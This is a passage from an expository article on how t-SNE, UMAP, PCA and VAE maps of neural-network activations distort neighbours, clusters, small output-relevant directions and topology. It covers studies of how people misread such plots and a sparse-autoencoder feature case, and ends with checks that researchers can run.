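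A two-dimensional plot cannot accurately show an activation with six neighbours when none of the six are neighbours of each other. If neighbours are points within a distance r, all six must lie within r of the central point but more than r from one another. The angle at the centre between any two must then be more than 60°. Six such angles add up to more than 360°, so only five neighbours fit. More neighbours fit in higher dimensions, because points 0.9r from the centre in perpendicular directions are 1.27r apart.

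Snoeck and colleagues prove that, for n points, nearly all possible patterns of neighbours need a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as log n. They cite an older and much stronger result for ordinary flat space, where nearly all patterns need at least n/15 dimensions, or 667 for 10,000 points.

Real activations don't have random patterns of neighbours, in which about half of all pairs are neighbours, and a useful map concerns only a few neighbours per point. Snoeck and colleagues show that patterns with few neighbours also usually need more dimensions as n grows, but their bound depends on the logarithm of n, so it grows slowly. With the constants in their main theorem, it rules out a plane only beyond about a million points. The theorems show that a perfect map is usually impossible, but they don't measure how bad a particular map is.

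Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on t-SNE and UMAP maps. The average mismatch was above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours. For larger datasets, much of the loss had already occurred in the PCA step that biologists usually run first.

### Clusters and outliers in t-SNE

t-SNE converts distances into probabilities. The probability that point i would pick point j as a neighbour is

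p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where d_ij is the distance between the points, k runs over all points other than i, and σ_i adjusts to how crowded the area around i is. The method then arranges the points on the page so that their distances there give similar probabilities.

Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of this formula by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), so the probabilities, and therefore the map, stay the same. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) derive several theorems from this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

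t-SNE can draw the same plot for clusters that are well separated and clusters that are barely separated. Suppose there are two clusters, with points 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart across clusters. The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67, where 0 means no separation and 1 is the highest possible score. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the score to 0.004, but t-SNE still draws the same two groups. Bergam and colleagues prove that any dataset with clusters has "impostors" of this kind, and construct one for a real dataset of 2,638 cells.

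They also prove that a t-SNE map can't show one point as extremely far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside clusters, which is a serious problem for anyone using a map to find unusual activations. Adding a single point midway between two high-dimensional clusters also made the clusters disappear from the map.

The impostors are less damaging than they seem. Adding C to every squared distance is equivalent to moving each point √(C/2) along its own new direction, perpendicular to all the others. The original directions are still there, and a network's next layer could use them to tell the clusters apart with a weighted sum. A t-SNE map can therefore reveal a real distinction that overall distances hide, although the gap between clusters on the map doesn't show how large the distinction is. Bergam and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that t-SNE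 separates clusters that are far enough apart in the original data.

### The elephant

Chari and Pachter concluded that two-dimensional maps do more harm than good when biologists explore cell data. To show how arbitrary the maps are, they trained an autoencoder to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types.

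Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected to the measures because they don't capture whether cells of the same type stay together. When they predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map, the predictions were over 90% accurate for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, but below 62% for PCA and the elephant. Every method lost most of the exact neighbours, but in t-SNE and UMAP the replacements were usually cells of the same type.

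The cell types came from clustering the same gene data, which could favour methods that emphasise clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose types they knew, and got the same result.

The reply by Lause and colleagues seems right about the elephant. Both teams accept that distances on the maps are unreliable, and neither recommends calculating anything from map positions. They still disagree about using the maps for exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend it, as long as people test any resulting idea on the full data. That condition is easier to meet for neural networks than for cells, because researchers can change an activation and run the network again.

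### Small differences that decide the output

Even a map with perfect distances could hide the differences that determine the network's output. Suppose a layer's activations vary independently along three directions, A, B and C, with variances of 9, 4 and 0.25, and the output depends only on whether C is positive. A two-number PCA code keeps A and B, which account for 13 of the total variance of 13.25, so its FVE is 0.98. But every reconstruction has the average value of C, so the network gives the same output for all of them. A code that kept only C would have an FVE of 0.02 and preserve every output.

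t-SNE and UMAP have the same problem because they start from distances. The average squared distance between two random activations here is 26.5, of which C contributes 0.5. A and B therefore largely determine which points are neighbours, and inputs with opposite answers appear mixed together. A viewer might conclude that the layer hasn't separated the two answers, although a single number in the activation separates them perfectly. This may be what happened to the confused cats and dogs on Pardo and colleagues' map. A two-component PCA plot is just as limited as a check on generated activations, as Luo and colleagues' results showed.

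One remedy is to scale each direction by how strongly the network's output responds to it. If the output responds ten times as strongly to C as to A or B, the scaled variances are 9, 4 and 25, and C becomes the most important direction. Rupprecht and colleagues did something similar when they weighted pixels by saliency. However, the map then depends on the chosen output and gives less weight to information that the network holds but doesn't use for that output.

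### Units that a VAE leaves unused

A VAE can drop C even if it has an unused unit. Posterior collapse occurs even in a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, where one can work out the best solution exactly, so it doesn't require a powerful decoder.

Suppose the loss is the squared error divided by 2s², plus the KL term, where s² is the error variance that the model assumes in each direction. In the best solution, each unit can follow one principal component of the data. For a component with variance λ, its unit carries

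½ ln(λ / s²) nats if λ is greater than s², and nothing otherwise

With s² = 1, the unit for A carries 1.10 nats and the unit for B carries 0.69, while the unit for C collapses. Each nat used to describe C would reduce the error term by less than a quarter of a nat, so leaving C out gives the lowest loss, and longer training wouldn't help. In a β-VAE the threshold for collapse is β × s², so with β = 5 the unit for B would collapse too.

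Reducing s² to 0.1 restores the unit for C, which then carries 0.46 nats, but it also raises A to 2.25 nats and B to 1.84. Including this one small direction therefore means letting more information through the whole bottleneck.

Collapse can be convenient, since nobody has to choose exactly the right number of units in advance. It is misleading when someone moves a slider, sees no change and concludes that the activations don't vary in any other way.

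Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, describe a test that finds unused units without any labels. It replaces the value of one unit with a random draw from the prior, decodes the new code and passes the result back through the encoder. The score for the unit is

M = √(½ × average squared change in the unit's re-encoded value)

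M is close to 0 for a collapsed unit and close to 1 for a unit whose new value is preserved in the round trip. In the linear example with s² = 1, M would be 0.89 for A, 0.75 for B and 0 for C. The same test shows whether changing one unit affects the others.

### Axes without a fixed meaning

A unit that carries information may still not represent a single property. The Gaussian prior is rotationally symmetric, so the codes match it equally well after a 45° rotation, as on Pardo and colleagues' map, and the decoder can undo the rotation. If one unit had tracked an object's size and the other its brightness, each would track a mixture of the two after the rotation.

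*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general version. For any prior with two or more independent, continuous units, there are infinitely many ways to mix the units so that each new one depends on all the old ones while the distribution of codes stays the same. One way is to convert each unit to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. The original and mixed codes can generate the same data, so we can't tell from the data alone which set of axes is meaningful.

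The team then trained over 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, such as shape and colour. They used six kinds of VAE, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds, and scored how well individual units matched individual factors. On average, the kind of VAE explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Kind and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. Neither the reconstruction error nor the KL term reliably showed which runs had scored well. Someone who trains one VAE on a network's activations and names its units is therefore relying partly on luck, although these experiments used simple images rather than activations.

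The theorem is about arbitrary data. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the same researchers point out that real data may have structure that leads models towards the right axes.

The encoder can also favour some axes over others, because it usually adds independent noise to each unit. In the linear example, the ideal noise has a variance of 1/9 in the unit for A and 1/4 in the unit for B, so the likely codes for an input form an ellipse lined up with the axes. After a 45° rotation the ellipse is tilted, and independent noise can no longer match it. The best choice is then a variance of 1/6.5 in both units. This raises the loss by ½ ln(42.25/36), or about 0.08 nats, so training favours the unrotated axes.

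However, this preference depends on variance, not meaning. If A and B had the same variance, the ellipse would be a circle and rotation would make no difference. If large objects in the data also tended to be bright, the preferred axes would mix size and brightness.

Extra information about the examples is more dependable. Locatello and colleagues suggest using the order of events, the results of interventions, or groups of examples known to share a factor. With a neural network, researchers can create pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and see which units' activations change.

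### Loops and holes

Sometimes the activations form a shape that doesn't fit in the latent space. For example, a network may represent the direction an object faces with activations that go round a circle as the object turns. If the code has only one unit, any continuous encoder must give the same code to some pair of opposite directions. This is because the difference between the codes for a direction and its opposite changes sign over half a turn, so it must be zero at some point. An encoder can avoid this only if its output jumps somewhere, which might put the neighbouring directions 359° and 1° at opposite ends of the line.

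A two-unit bottleneck can represent a circle, but the Gaussian prior is densest at the centre, where the circle is empty. About 12% of random codes from the prior fall within 0.5 of the centre. Training may distort the circle by squeezing it inwards to fill the hole. If the hole remains, the decoder still produces an activation for every point inside it, so someone exploring the map will find activations that the network being studied never produces.

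Chari and Pachter applied UMAP to points from a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. None of the maps recovered the sheet, and at some settings the sheet broke into pieces that looked like separate clusters.

Researchers can give the VAE a circular latent space if they already know that a property is circular. Otherwise, they can use Leeb and colleagues' round trip, which decodes a latent code and then encodes the result. If the new code is far from the original, the original is probably in a hole. If changing either of two units also changes the other after the round trip, the two may jointly represent something circular, so it makes sense to interpret them together.

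### Equal steps with unequal effects

Distances in the latent space also depend on the decoder. Suppose a decoder with one unit computes x = z³. A step from z = 0 to 0.1 changes x by 0.001, and a step of the same length from 2 to 2.1 changes it by 1.261. With more units, a small step dz changes the decoded activation by J·dz, where the matrix J holds the decoder's slopes at that point. The squared length of the change is

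‖dx‖² = dzᵀ (JᵀJ) dz

Raval and colleagues used the pull-back metric, JᵀJ, to measure the lengths of their paths when they tested for curvature. These lengths stay the same if someone stretches or bends the latent space and adjusts the decoder to match, but straight-line distances between codes change.

Shading on a map could show where the decoder stretches it most. For t-SNE and UMAP, which have no decoder, *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software that shows where a map distorts the original distances.

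The pull-back metric weights all directions in activation space equally, so a path that is long under this metric could leave the network's output unchanged. To measure the effect on the output, one can calculate the Jacobian J of the decoder and the network's remaining layers together.

### How people read the plots

Many readers of such plots don't know about these limits. In a study by Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Literacy*, 44 university students answered multiple-choice questions about scatterplots. They got 97.3% right when they only had to read the plot, but 57.7% when they had to interpret a PCA plot and 56.8% for t-SNE, where guessing would give 25%. One question tested whether students would wrongly treat distance on a t-SNE plot as distance in the original data, by asking how different two wines were given their positions on the plot.

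Students who knew more about a method also interpreted its plots better, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. This doesn't prove that teaching people about the methods would help, since the study didn't control what the students learned beforehand.

Researchers make similar mistakes. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, density or how well classes are separated. The papers often used them for those purposes anyway, and over 40% gave no reason for their choice of method. Switching to PCA doesn't fully solve the problem, since about half of the papers that used it did so for unsuitable tasks. The advice about outliers needs a caveat, because Bergam and colleagues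 proved that t-SNE can't show extreme ones.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 practitioners who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to make a plot attractive or easy to interpret, and three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise anything less familiar. de Bodt and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer eye-catching plots, and that clear separation between classes helps make a plot eye-catching. So published plots probably exaggerate clusters more than a typical run would.

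What a low-dimensional plot leaves out or distorts matters most when the plot is used as evidence. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use these plots to confirm ideas as well as to explore data. If someone adjusts the settings until the expected clusters appear, the clusters are no longer a test of the idea.

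### A feature with two meanings

A map can still show something that other methods miss. White (2024), in *VISTA*, studied features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A language model had already labelled each feature, and it labelled one "references to muscle-related subjects and terminology".

White ran 200,000 short image captions through the model and kept the 4,000 that activated the muscle feature most strongly. UMAP arranged these captions on a map, and an image generator drew a picture for each area from the captions there. One large cluster showed muscular figures. Another showed things like moustaches and mushrooms, whose captions had nothing to do with muscles but contained words beginning with M. About 40% of the 4,000 captions did not refer to muscles.

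The map was not very accurate. White scored it by the share of each caption's nearest neighbours that were the same on the map and in the original space, minus the share expected by chance. The best score was 0.273, using 200 neighbours, so about 65 of the 200 matched. That was enough to separate two large groups, and the finding doesn't depend on exact positions because anyone can check it by reading the captions in each cluster.

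The 40% may overstate how much the M words reveal about the feature's main role. Image captions seldom mention muscles, so the top 4,000 captions could include many that activated the feature only weakly. White also describes the effect of the M words as weak. One could test the spelling explanation directly by comparing the feature's response to "mushroom" and "mustache" with its response to similar words that start with other letters.

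For another feature, the automatic label was about legal and financial obligations, but the captions on the map contained pairs of alternatives, such as "sunset or sunrise". White suggests that the label may have come from a different kind of text. Either way, the map showed that the label didn't describe how the feature behaved on these captions.

### Checks a user can run

The simplest check is to measure how many neighbours a map preserves, as White did. It's best to do this separately for each area of the map, since a good average can hide a bad region. If the activations have class labels, one can also check a cluster without using the map. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, count outwards through each activation's nearest neighbours in the full space until they reach one from a different class. High counts for most of a class mean that it forms one solid cluster.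 Low counts mean that other classes break it up, and an even spread of counts suggests that it overlaps with another class. The method ignores the distances between activations, so it can't show the width of the gaps between clusters.

The next check is to make the map several times with different random seeds. With a VAE, this means retraining it and rotating the new codes to match the old ones as closely as possible, since a rotation alone doesn't matter. Groups that appear in only some runs are weak evidence.

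Patterns that appear every time a projection method is run can still be false. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On one dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On another, made of random points from a three-dimensional Gaussian, the maps were almost identical, with dense and sparse patches that the underlying distribution doesn't have. They recommend changing the data slightly before each run by adding noise or leaving out some points. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patterns with little effect on the maps' average quality.

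None of these checks involves the network's behaviour, so they would all miss the loss of direction C. A substitution test would detect it, because the network would give the same answer to every input. The test needs a decoder, which an autoencoder already has. For t-SNE or UMAP, a network such as NNInv could serve as the decoder, but then either the map or the decoder could cause a bad result.

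The average result of a substitution test can also be misleading. If a lost direction affects the answer for only one input in a hundred, the network will still give its normal answer at least 99% of the time. It therefore helps to look at the individual inputs whose answers change. If most of them have something in common, such as a rare word or an unusual viewpoint, that is probably what the code has left out.
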